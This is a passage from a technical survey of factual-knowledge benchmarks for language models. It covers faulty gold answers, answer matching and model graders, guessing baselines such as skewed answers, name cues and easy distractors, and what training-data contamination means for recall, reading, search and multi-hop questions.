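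The check may also be looser than the description of step 4 suggests. The paper's main text says that the query's results must equal the answer set, but its appendix says that a single shared answer is enough. Under the looser rule, a question could pass with missing or wrong answers in its set. For instance, one question asks which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic house. The gold set contains the House of Savoy, which is correct, along with two individuals and "pope". (The auditors rejected this question partly for the wrong reason, as they described the House of Savoy as an individual.)

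DRBENCHER had more faults left after its automatic checks. Besides recalculating the answers, these checks compared the clues with Wikipedia and were meant to remove ambiguous questions. Human reviewers found that 86 of the remaining 354 questions were faulty, so 76% were valid.

| Cause | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong data | 30 | 35% |
| Ambiguous description | 24 | 28% |
| Language model misstated or invented a fact | 19 | 22% |
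| Wrong thing identified | 9 | 10% |
| Fact attached to the wrong thing in a chain | 4 | 5% |

Questions about companies account for 22 of the 30 cases of outdated data. Companies publish new figures every quarter, so an answer can be out of date within months. Outdated answers would probably be less common in a benchmark about past awards or terms of office with stated dates.

The model's errors are harder to prevent because they can occur even when the stored facts are correct. Wikidata's relation "found in taxon" means scientists have detected a chemical compound in an organism. The model rewrote this as "produced by", although an organism can contain a compound from its food. The mistake recurred in several of the biochemistry questions.

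### Matching names

Once the gold answers are settled, a program has to decide whether each response matches them. The simplest method, exact match, accepts a response only if it is the same as a gold answer or one of its aliases, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Exact match takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it depends on a complete list of names for each answer.

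Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting as Probing*, found gaps in such lists when they entered a competition to fill in missing objects with a language model. The organisers' list for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration didn't include "NASA". GPT-3 also lost credit for "aluminum" because the list had only the British spelling, "aluminium".

Adding aliases from Wikidata raised the average F1 score on the test data only slightly, from 0.676 to 0.689. No list can include every form of a name. For the place where the musician Avicii died, the gold answer was "muscat" and GPT-3 wrote "muscat, oman", which is correct and more precise. Names also change, and GPT-3 gave the programmer Kent Beck's employer as "facebook", the old name of the company listed in the gold answer as "meta platforms". Employer had the lowest F1 score of the 12 relations in Alivanistos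 and colleagues' comparison of question styles, at 0.23 or 0.26 depending on the style. They suspect that their overall results were better than the scores indicate, because some gold answers were incomplete or lacked aliases.

Looser matching can accept answers it should reject. PopQA's rule accepts a response if any part of it matches a gold answer. If the gold answer is "Muscat", the rule would accept "Muscat, Oman", but also "either Muscat or Dubai" and "not Muscat".

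### Model graders and levels of detail

A model grader is a language model that compares each response with the gold answer and decides whether they mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues call on GPT-4o-mini only when exact match fails. Their results on the KGQAGen questions show how much the marking method matters:

| Model, answering from memory | Exact match | With model grader |
|---|---|---|
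| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6.9% | 12.3% |

The two Llama models swap ranks, although the difference between them is small under both methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the grader recovering correct answers that exact match misses. This is plausible, but an overly lenient grader would also raise the scores. This grader checks only the responses that exact match has rejected, so it can never lower a score.

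*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives its grader four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct and other. "Partially" is for responses that are right at a different level of detail, such as a country where the gold answer is a city. The score leaves out responses with the last two labels, which made up less than 5% of the total:

```
score = correct / (correct + incorrect)
```

Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of responses, so the choice between them has little effect on the results. However, a comparison with human markers would be better evidence that the two graders are accurate.

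Benchmark makers can also add less detailed answers to the gold set. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) did this for EntityQuestions with the help of a language model. For "Where did Marcel Gaumont die?", the new set contains Paris, Île-de-France and France, ordered from most to least detailed. About 60% of the questions have three answers. With the answers ordered this way, a benchmark can give some credit for "France" but more for "Paris".

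These levels have to be set separately for each question. *Granuscore* (2026) points out that "England" occurs at different levels of detail in the same dataset. It is a precise answer to which country a team represents, but a vague answer to where a person was born.

### Ranking a fixed list of answers

BEAR avoids the problem of matching names because the model doesn't write an answer. Wiland and colleagues put each possible answer into the template and calculate how probable the model finds the resulting sentence. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

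```
log p(sentence) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)
```

The paper illustrates this with the capital of Uganda:

| Sentence | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

The first sentence has the highest value, so the model scores the point. BERT and similar models also use the words that come after a gap, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the program hides each token in turn, together with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

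Longer names add more negative terms to the sum, but Wiland and colleagues found that dividing by the number of tokens to correct for this usually made the results worse. If a model splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", the last piece is almost certain once the first two are there. That piece would raise the word's average, so averaging would favour long words over short ones such as "gift".

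The method works for names of any length and needs no aliases. But it tests whether a model ranks the right answer above a limited set of alternatives, which is easier than producing it. Random guessing would score 4.7% on BEAR. The method also requires the model's probabilities for sentences researchers supply, which many commercial services don't provide. Faulty gold answers can still cause marking errors, because the program compares the top-ranked option with the stored fact.

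### How wrong gold answers change scores

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong gold answer. Let a be the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and b the share of faulty questions for which it happens to give the wrong answer that the benchmark expects. Its score S is then:

```
S = (1 − e) × a + e × b
```

A model that always gives the true answer has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 24% of the gold answers are wrong, it can't score above 76%. WebQSP's 52% isn't a strict limit, because a model can still get the point for a question with an incomplete gold set if it names one of the listed answers, and for an ambiguous question if it picks the intended meaning.

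Wrong gold answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the gold answers are wrong, about the rate Zhang and colleagues found for KGQAGen, and a model answers 96% of all questions correctly. It would score about 92%, and about half of the responses marked wrong would in fact be correct. A model that is right only 20% of the time would lose less than one point.

If b is the same for two models, the errors don't change their order, but they shrink the difference between them by a factor of 1 − e. With 48% of the answers wrong, a true lead of 4 points becomes about 2, and the benchmark needs nearly four times as many questions to detect it. If b differs, the order can change. Outdated answers favour models that learned from older text, as in this invented example, where 10% of the answers are outdated:

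| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 90% of sound questions | 80% | 76% |
| Agreement with the 10% of outdated answers | 5% | 60% |
| Score | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The older model scores higher overall, although it answers fewer of the sound questions correctly. With these numbers, the newer model would need a lead of more than 6 points on the sound questions to overtake it.

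Ma and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind when they repaired InfoSeek and tested several systems on 1,924 questions before and after. ReflectiVA led IBA by 37.3% to 34.5% before the repairs, but IBA led by 42.4% to 38.1% afterwards. Wiki-PRF, the best system, led IBA by 10.4 points before the repairs and by 1.2 points afterwards.

The repairs changed both questions and answers, and the new question wording seems to have mattered more. When a third system, EchoSight, had already found the right article, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% on questions where Ma and colleagues had changed only the wording, but hardly at all where they had changed only the answer. Three of the researchers also helped to develop IBA, the system that gained most, so an independent repair of the same questions would be useful.

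To compare two models, human annotators need to check only the gold answers to questions on which the models' responses differ. If both models give the same response to a question, correcting its gold answer changes both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

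## Right answers by guessing

A model can answer a question correctly without having learned the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden". The answer counts as correct whether the model has learned where Lindgren was born or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden.

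A successful guess is a right answer that the model would have given even if its training data had contained nothing about the subject. In recall, the model retrieves a fact it learned in training. Contamination, an overlap between the benchmark and the training data, gives the model more to recall, but keeping test questions out of the training data doesn't prevent guessing. For example, a model can guess the birthplace of a Swedish author who became known only after its knowledge cutoff.

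Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model filled the blank correctly, so successful guesses also counted. They acknowledged that BERT might be relying on words that often occur together. Saynova and colleagues later examined 1,209 facts that other researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, chosen because the model completed them all correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers probably came from cues in the name or the template. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

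### Skewed answers

If most questions about a relation have the same answer, a model can score well by always giving that answer, regardless of the subject of the question. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about which continent a place is on. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that "jazz" makes up over 70% of LAMA's answers about musical genre.

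A simple correction estimates how much a model knows beyond such a baseline. Suppose that it knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest, and that each guess is right with probability b. Its accuracy a is then:

```
a = k + (1 − k) × b,   so   k = (a − b) / (1 − b)
```

For a model that scores 80% on the continent questions, this gives (0.80 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.08 / 0.28, or about 0.29. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark about training neural networks, tested the same equation by varying the number of options and setting b to one divided by that number. The equation closely fitted the scores of all four models.

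The correction assumes that the model is as likely to know an Antarctic place as any other. If 72 of 100 questions are about Antarctica, a model that knows 8 of the other 28 places and answers "Antarctica" to everything else also scores 80%, but it knows 8% of the facts, not the 29% that the formula gives. The formula can also underestimate what a model knows. A model that knows 60% of the facts and never guesses would get a corrected score of −0.43.

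Petroni and colleagues published a constant-answer baseline with LAMA in 2019. For each relation, the baseline always gives the most common answer in the test. The last column below applies the correction to their published averages, so it is only a rough guide.

| Part of LAMA | Constant answer | Larger BERT | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, one-to-one relations | 1.8% | 74.5% | 74% |
| Wikidata, many-to-one relations | 23.9% | 34.2% | 14% |
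| Wikidata, many-to-many relations | 22.0% | 24.3% | 3% |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 1.9% | 1.4% | below zero |

BERT had clearly learned many capitals, but on many-to-many relations it barely beat a program that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer in the test. The comparison is slightly unfair to BERT, which had no information about how common each answer was in the test.

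Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a dataset called WIKI-UNI to remove the skew in LAMA's answers. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every answer occurs equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. The larger BERT model's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. The model's answers changed little, and the five it gave most often for each relation still made up 52% of its responses, compared with 58% on LAMA.

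Part of the drop may instead occur because giving every answer equal weight brings in more facts about little-known places and things, which BERT was less likely to have learned. Cao and colleagues therefore also tested templates without a subject, as Zhao and colleagues later did. In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions for the template alone had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions for the full sentences. Cao and colleagues called this "guided guessing", in which the template sets the range of answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

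A template can even score higher when it expresses the wrong relation. For the relation "work location", "[X] used to work in [Y]" got 11% right on LAMA and "[X] was born in [Y]" got 40%, because BERT's usual completions of the second template were closer to LAMA's most common answers. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in templates that a program had tuned to raise scores. The best of these raised the smaller BERT's score from 37.1% to 49.4% on LAMA, but only from 20.0% to 23.1% on WIKI-UNI. Always giving the answer that the tuned template favoured scored 16.5% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI.

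A template can also keep a model from giving a correct answer it has learned. Asked about the religion of Albanians, BERT answered "Christian", the answer that template tends to produce. When Xu and colleagues subtracted the model's internal representation of the bare template from that of the full sentence, the answer changed to "Muslim", which the benchmark counts as correct. These experiments mostly used BERT and similar models, so their figures can't be applied to today's chatbots. But the skew is in the questions, so any model can benefit from it.

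### Names that give the answer away

Including equal numbers of each answer doesn't prevent correct guesses when the subject's name contains the answer, as in a question about who makes the Apple Watch. A surname gives a weaker clue to a person's nationality or native language. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found in *E-BERT* that BERT relied on such clues even when they were misleading. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

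Poerner and colleagues removed LAMA questions whose answers could be guessed from the subject's name. They first deleted every question whose answer is part of the name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then gave BERT each part of a person's name in a sentence such as "Nilsson is a common name in the following language", followed by a blank, and deleted the original question if the right answer was among BERT's top three guesses. This second step removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

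They then compared the smaller BERT with a version that received a list of numbers in place of each name. The numbers, calculated from Wikipedia's text and links, identified the subject without showing how its name is spelled.

| Questions | BERT | Version without spelled names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the first step | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| After both steps | 20.2% | 28.2% |

BERT lost 9 points and the other version lost 1, so the remaining questions were much harder only for a model that relied on spelling. The filtered score may still understate BERT's knowledge. BERT may have learned that the singer Tommy Nilsson speaks Swedish, but the filter deletes the question because BERT could also have guessed the answer from his name.

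BEAR applies a broader form of the first step, removing subjects whose names share words with the answer or are spelled similarly. It also uses each answer equally often, so giving the same answer every time scores only 4% on a relation with 25 possible answers. Models scored lower on BEAR's facts than on LAMA's when the relations, templates and marking were the same. The smaller BERT did very well on LAMA's questions about manufacturers and much worse on BEAR's. Obscure subjects are unlikely to explain the difference, since BEAR favors well-known ones.

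Random guessing would score only 4.7% on BEAR, so correcting for it changes little for strong models. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters drops from 66.9% to about 65%, while the weakest model in the comparison drops from 11.4% to about 7%. But this baseline covers only random choice. Comparing spellings doesn't reveal that "Nilsson" suggests Swedish, so a benchmark with questions about language or nationality needs a separate check.

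In one such check, Saynova and colleagues put the names of invented people into templates and kept the answers that a model repeated across several paraphrases. The model can't have learned anything about these people, so a consistent answer must come from the name or the template. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14 to 20% of invented names.

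*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) sets a stricter standard for whether a model knows a person. The response must contain at least one specific, verified fact that goes beyond the question and that the model couldn't have guessed. The instructions also invite the model to answer "unknown" if it doesn't recognise the name. Template questions can get closer to this standard by asking for a date of birth or a spouse instead of a nationality.

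### Wrong options that are easy to rule out

Multiple-choice questions add another way to guess, because a model may be able to eliminate wrong options. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses facts that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff and gives the model a passage containing the answer. One question asks which sports team Lionel Messi belongs to, and the options are Inter Miami, Paris Saint-Germain, "Prime Minister of Romania" and "Unknown".

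The third option is a randomly picked answer to another question, and it isn't a team. "Unknown" is never the right answer in this benchmark. A model that rules out both has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, rather than 25%. Correcting GPT-4o's score of 92.8% on such questions for guessing gives 90% with a baseline of 25% and 86% with a baseline of 50%.

Paris Saint-Germain, Messi's former club, is the only strong wrong option. For questions that combine several facts, such as who coaches Messi's team, Wu and colleagues left out the outdated answer and used two random ones instead. The table shows the scores when the model received only the relevant passages. A written answer had to match a gold answer exactly.

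| Model | One fact, written answer | One fact, with options | Several facts, written answer | Several facts, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 92.8% | 71.5% | 97.9% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 66.8% | 80.1% | 26.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 42.7% | 82.1% | 13.3% | 97.5% |

Exact matching rejects some correct written answers, which explains part of the difference between the formats. It doesn't explain why questions that combine several facts were harder than the others when the answer had to be written, but easier when it could be chosen from options. The most likely reason is that only one option was plausible, so Llama 2's score of 97.5% is poor evidence that it can combine facts.

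Jo and Choi (2026), in *HiddenPathQA*, chose better wrong options for a benchmark built on Wikidata. In most of their questions, the three wrong names are of the same type as the right answer and close to it in the knowledge base. (The fifth option is always "None".) For example, a question about which disease a drug can treat offers other diseases as wrong options. But a closely related option is more likely than a random one to be correct as well, and Wikidata may lack the fact that would show this, so somebody has to check the close options by hand.

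Benchmark makers can check whether the options give away the answer by showing a model the options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer this way. It reached 83% on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 39% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, where chance is 25%. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5, without special training for the task, got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone. Such a score isn't always pure guessing, since a capable model may infer the question from the options and then recall the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses the test to flag questions that a majority of three models can answer from the options alone.

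### Cues in true-or-false statements

Detectors that read a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones can also succeed by using cues. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied how the accuracy of such detectors depends on model size and the number of labelled examples. They built about 1.15 million statements from 37 Wikidata relations, with one hand-written template for each.

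Every subject appears in one true and one false statement. The false statement differs only in its object, which is of the right type but is true of a different subject. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the army with the United States Marine Corps, in which someone else in the data served. A detector that always answers "true" would be right half the time. The swap produces a false statement only if the subject has a single object, so Wu and Wei chose relations where subjects nearly always have just one.

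They also dropped every fact whose subject and object share a word, since the shared word in a pair like "Apple Watch" and "Apple" would give away the true statement. To keep famous names from dominating, they sorted the subjects into ten groups by fame and sampled from each, taking at most 30,000 subjects per relation.

Some spelling cues got past the word filter. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that read one statement at a time. Its score was the chance of ranking a random true statement and a random false one in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.85 on "given name" and 0.61 on "subclass of". In one pair, the true statement is "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", and the false one has "Angelo" instead. The filter misses the match between "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi" because of the apostrophe, so a classifier can use the similar spelling to recognize the true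 statement. Wu and Wei reported the problem but left both relations in the test set.

Other published pairs are easy because the false option is implausible. One gives the original language of the film *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* as Hindi in the true statement and Korean in the false one. Another places A. Boovaraghamoorthy in either the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam or the National Socialist German Workers' Party. Both options are political parties, but a reader who has never heard of him can still choose correctly. A detector that succeeds on such pairs may be responding to how plausible a statement is, not to whether the model has learned that it is true. This matters less for Wu and Wei's main question, how errors shrink with size and data, than it would for a claim that a detector can recognise lies. A stricter version would use another Indian politician's party as the false option.

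### Baselines to publish

Each route to a lucky answer has a matching test, and most of them cost little to run:

| Baseline | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Constant answer | Give the relation's most common answer to every question |
| Template only | Hide the subject and score the model's favourite answer |
| Name only | Ask what the name alone suggests, and score that as the answer |
| Options only | Show the options without the question |
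| Words only, for true-or-false data | Train a simple classifier on the words and spelling of single statements |

If a model gives confident answers about invented people, how often it does so should also be published next to its score. The baselines can't be added together, because guessing from a name and guessing a common answer often produce the same answer. It is safer to correct the score using only the highest baseline and to print the uncorrected score beside the result. Makers should also report every baseline separately for each relation, because averages can hide large differences. LAMA's constant-answer baseline averages 22% over its Wikidata relations but reaches 72% for continents.

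## What contamination means when questions ask for facts

Contamination lets a model answer correctly because its training data overlapped with the test. This is plainly a fault in a mathematics test, where the model is supposed to work out the answer. It is less clearly a fault when the questions ask for public facts, because a model can reliably name the holder of an office only if its training data included that information.

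### Three kinds of exposure

Take the question "Who was president of Finland in 2010?", whose answer is Tarja Halonen. Training data can overlap with it in three ways:

- **Item exposure:** the training data contain the benchmark's own question with its answer, for instance because a web crawler copied the benchmark's files.
- **Fact exposure:** they contain the fact in any wording, such as a sentence that gives Halonen's term as 2000 to 2012.
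- **Format exposure:** they contain other questions made from the same template, such as "Who was president of Portugal in 1998?"

A translated or reworded copy of the question and answer still counts as item exposure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, make this distinction by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Nobody could have translated a private file, but an article about Halonen would have been online anyway. Their terms for the three kinds are roughly "direct", "derivative" and "distributional" contamination. Such categories are hard to apply consistently. Two outside coders who applied the scheme to published evaluations agreed with a median kappa of only 0.21.

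*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) gives an older and broader definition, which covers any exposure to benchmark data during training that distorts the results. It has four levels of severity. From mildest to most severe, they are exposure to text on the same topic or from the same source as the benchmark, to information about the benchmark, such as how common each answer is, to the questions without answers, and to the questions with answers. On this scale, training on the Wikipedia article behind a question is already mild contamination. That makes sense for a test of reading, but in a test of recall it would cast doubt on nearly every right answer.

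Exposure to a benchmark item normally includes exposure to the fact it tests, except when the gold answer is wrong. For example, WebQSP's gold answer to the question of where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". A model that gives this answer has very probably seen the item, because no article about Murray would suggest a year as the place.

### Where questions and training data come from

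Benchmark makers take facts from Wikidata and often passages from Wikipedia, and developers train models on both. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large open collection of training text, calls Wikipedia and similar sites staples of such collections. Wikidata has been less common because its files aren't ordinary text, but some developers now convert it to text. The collection in *Common Corpus* (2025) includes all of Wikidata as simple strings of words, such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". The Dutch collection in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) leaves out Wikipedia because of its licence and uses sentences made from Wikidata instead.

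Text of this kind is very close to a template question such as "What is Franz Liszt's country of citizenship?", which has the same words in a different order and leaves out the answer. Seeing such text is still fact exposure, since a private benchmark would not have prevented it, but it may help a model almost as much as seeing the test item would. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. They studied programming problems and logic puzzles, where such duplicates share a method. A question about a single fact has no method to share, so almost any clear statement of the fact would meet their standard.

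Most of the facts are easy to find online, even without converted copies of Wikidata. Uddin and colleagues asked three people to search for answers to questions from TempReason and two similar benchmarks, opening at most five web articles per question. The three people found between 88% and 98.8% of the answers, depending on the question set. Any model trained on large amounts of web text has therefore probably seen many of these facts, but this doesn't show which ones a particular model has learned.

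### Why overlap can inflate a score

The argument that overlap makes a score too high has three premises:

1. Readers take the score as a measure of some ability, A.
2. A model can answer the question by a route that doesn't need A.
3. Overlap with the training data opens that route.

A right answer therefore no longer shows that the model used A. The overlap inflates the score only if the model uses the other route to answer questions it would get wrong using A.

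Much of the dispute over contamination is about the first premise. According to Angulo and colleagues, earlier access to information is contamination only when it lets the model reach the score without the ability that the score is supposed to show. The same access can therefore invalidate one interpretation of a score but not another.

A simple equation shows how large the effect could be. Let p be the share of questions that a model can answer with A, and q the share of the remaining questions for which overlap supplies the right answer:

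```
score = p + (1 − p) × q
```

When q is 0.4, a model that can answer 60% of the questions with A scores 76%, and one that can answer 90% scores 94%. Overlap raises the weaker model's score more, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 18.

GPT-4 answered 40% of TempReason's dated questions correctly without a passage and 66% with one, but p is hard to find in practice from these two scores alone. If memory helps equally often on questions that the model can and can't answer by reading, q is 0.4 and p is about 43%. But p could be as high as 66% if GPT-4 could also have answered every remembered question by reading, or as low as 26% if memory helped only where reading failed. All three estimates assume that the passage never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

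### One question in four settings

The question about Finland's president can serve as a test of four different abilities:

| Setting | What a right answer should show | Fact exposure | Item exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The model has learned such facts and can recall them | What the test measures | Spoils the test |
| With a passage | It can read and compare dates | Spoils the test | Spoils the test |
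| With search | It can find the answer | Spoils the test | Spoils the test |
| As a step in a chain | It can combine facts | Depends on which facts appeared together | Spoils the test |

A closed-book recall test is meant to measure whether a model remembers what it read in training, such as Halonen's term, so the second premise fails for fact exposure. It holds for item exposure because a score on PopQA's questions is useful mainly as an estimate of how well the model recalls the many facts that aren't in the test. A model trained on the questions has had extra practice on those facts only, so its score no longer represents the others. It may also have learned to give an answer only when the question has the exact wording it saw in training.

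Even if a model has not seen the benchmark's questions before, a correct closed-book answer to a question with a date is poor evidence that it can reason about time. The model may have read that President Halonen gave a speech in 2010, which lets it name Finland's president that year without comparing dates. It may not need the year at all. Tan and colleagues found that in TEMPLAMA, an earlier set of dated questions, the most frequent answer for each subject was correct for 70.69% of the questions. A model that links Finland's presidency only with Halonen would be right for any full calendar year of her term.

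When the question comes with a passage, the model should find Halonen's term in the text and check that it includes 2010. Fact exposure lets it skip both steps. Researchers can test for this by changing the passage. When Uddin and colleagues replaced the right answers in TempReason's passages with random names, GPT-4's accuracy on the dated questions, marked against the changed text, fell from 66% to 28%. They attribute such drops to memorised facts. Odd or inconsistent passages could also have confused the model, although a manual check found few inconsistencies.

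In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made the replacements more carefully. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and produced ten versions with invented names and altered numbers, using rules to keep dates in order and totals correct. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did worse with the invented versions, by up to 15.7 percentage points for one type of question. Yet their wrong answers rarely matched the real-world answer to the original question. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that directly reciting a memorised answer is not the main cause of the errors. The real names in the original texts could still have prompted the right answers from memory, which this finding does less to test because an invented name is unlikely to make a model think of the real one.

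If a system with a search tool already knows about Halonen, it can search for her name to confirm its answer, which is easier than finding a president it doesn't know. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this behaviour on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. One model answered 44.5% of the questions without tools when given four attempts at each. When models did have tools, more than half of their searches started from information they had produced themselves rather than from anything they had found.

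The study then took a fixed collection of documents and removed every one that supported an answer. Six models averaged 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents, compared with 26.1% when they didn't search. This fits the idea that the models use search to confirm guesses and drop the guesses they find no support for. But some of the remaining documents were close to the topic and misleading, which could explain part of the fall.

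Researchers disagree on what to call it when a model can answer questions without searching. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of 3,869 questions without retrieval, which the paper treats as a sign of data contamination. *LiveBrowseComp* describes the problem as "not merely data contamination", because broad knowledge can be enough to answer a question that never appeared in training. A closed-book score can't distinguish the two cases. The distinction matters little for a search test, since the model can skip the search either way, but it does affect the remedy. Keeping the questions private would prevent models from training on them, but not from learning the same facts elsewhere.

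A model with search may also find the gold answers during the test if the benchmark is online. Angulo and colleagues call this "acquired" contamination. It falls outside the three kinds of exposure because it doesn't require anything to be in the training data. It also has to be checked for each run, since web access may differ between runs.

Some questions use a fact as one step in a chain, such as "Who was president of Finland in the year Spain first won the men's football World Cup?" A model answering from memory needs both facts, so separate exposure to each is expected. But the model can skip the intermediate step if its training text mentions the start and end of the chain together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in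 the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer, the United States, appears in so many texts about Johansson that a model could produce it without using the year of her birth, 1984.

To block this shortcut, Yang and colleagues built chains from Wikidata triples and searched about 4.8 billion public documents. They removed every chain whose first and last entities were named in the same document. This and other checks left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 candidates. Yang and colleagues also judged 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset to be open to shortcuts.

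They then looked only at chains where a model knew both facts, and didn't let it write down the middle step. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the middle step was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year, as in the question about Finland and Spain. Models did much better when they could write out the steps. A model can therefore know each fact in a chain and still fail to answer the question. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports similar failures on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", even when a model could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

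Format exposure can affect any of the four settings, but some of its effects are harmless. Solved examples raised Llama 3's score on MyriadLAMA mostly by showing what kind of answer was expected. Training on similar questions could do the same, which would bring a recall score closer to what the model knows. But it would be unfair to compare that score with the score of a model that had no such practice. A model can also learn from practice questions that most of LAMA's continent questions have the answer "Antarctica", which raises its score without adding knowledge of any particular place.

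### Should the facts be new or familiar?

Some benchmark makers accept only facts that are newer than the models they test, while others choose facts that the models have probably seen.

A model can't have memorized a fact that didn't exist when its training ended, so a right answer must come from the passage, the search or a guess. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore requires facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built and excludes prominent events, since later training could add those within days. Every model it tested scored below 2% without search. A fixed set of questions loses this protection as it ages, because each new model may have learned more of the answers.

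A recall test should use facts from the model's training data, since a model can't recall a fact it wasn't trained on. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a collection of tests for factual accuracy, includes a recall test in which Wikipedia must support every answer. The paper explains that this makes it likely that the facts were in the models' training data, so the score reflects how well the models recall them. For the same reason, *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) builds a recall test from triples and keeps only subjects and objects with a Wikipedia page. Without such a filter, a wrong answer could mean either that the model can't recall the fact or that the fact wasn't in its training data.

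The two positions are compatible as long as each maker states what the score measures. *The FACTS Leaderboard* takes different approaches in different tests. Its search test doesn't require the facts to be missing from training data, because nobody could guarantee that for every model when their data and cutoff dates differ. Instead, it uses obscure subjects and chains of facts, some of them built from Google's knowledge base, to make a memorised answer less likely, though they can't rule it out.

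In recall tests, a model has probably seen a fact that appears on Wikipedia, but the benchmark maker usually can't confirm this because developers rarely publish their training data. Tests with new facts have the opposite problem, because a model updated after its stated cutoff may know more than the maker assumes.

### What models store and what they can recall

Even if a model did meet a fact in training, it may not be able to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures this with a benchmark called WikiProfile, which has 2,150 facts and ten questions about each. For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money names Bobby Paterson as the bassist who founded it with three former members of Friends Again. From this sentence, a language model produced:

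- two tasks that supply the article's text up to the bassist's name, one asking the model to continue the text and the other asking a question about what comes next;
- two differently worded direct questions, which ask for the bassist;
- two reverse questions, such as "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?";
- a multiple-choice version of each of the four direct and reverse questions.

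Thirteen models answered every question eight times, with and without "thinking", meaning step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct. The study then defines two terms:

```
encoded:  the model passes at least one of the 2 tasks that supply the text
known:    the model passes all 4 direct and reverse questions
```

"Encoded" is meant to show that the model has stored the fact, so the researchers always measured it without thinking, to keep models from working out the answer. "Known" requires that the model can recall the fact in different wordings and in both directions. Combining the two gives five profiles:

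| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

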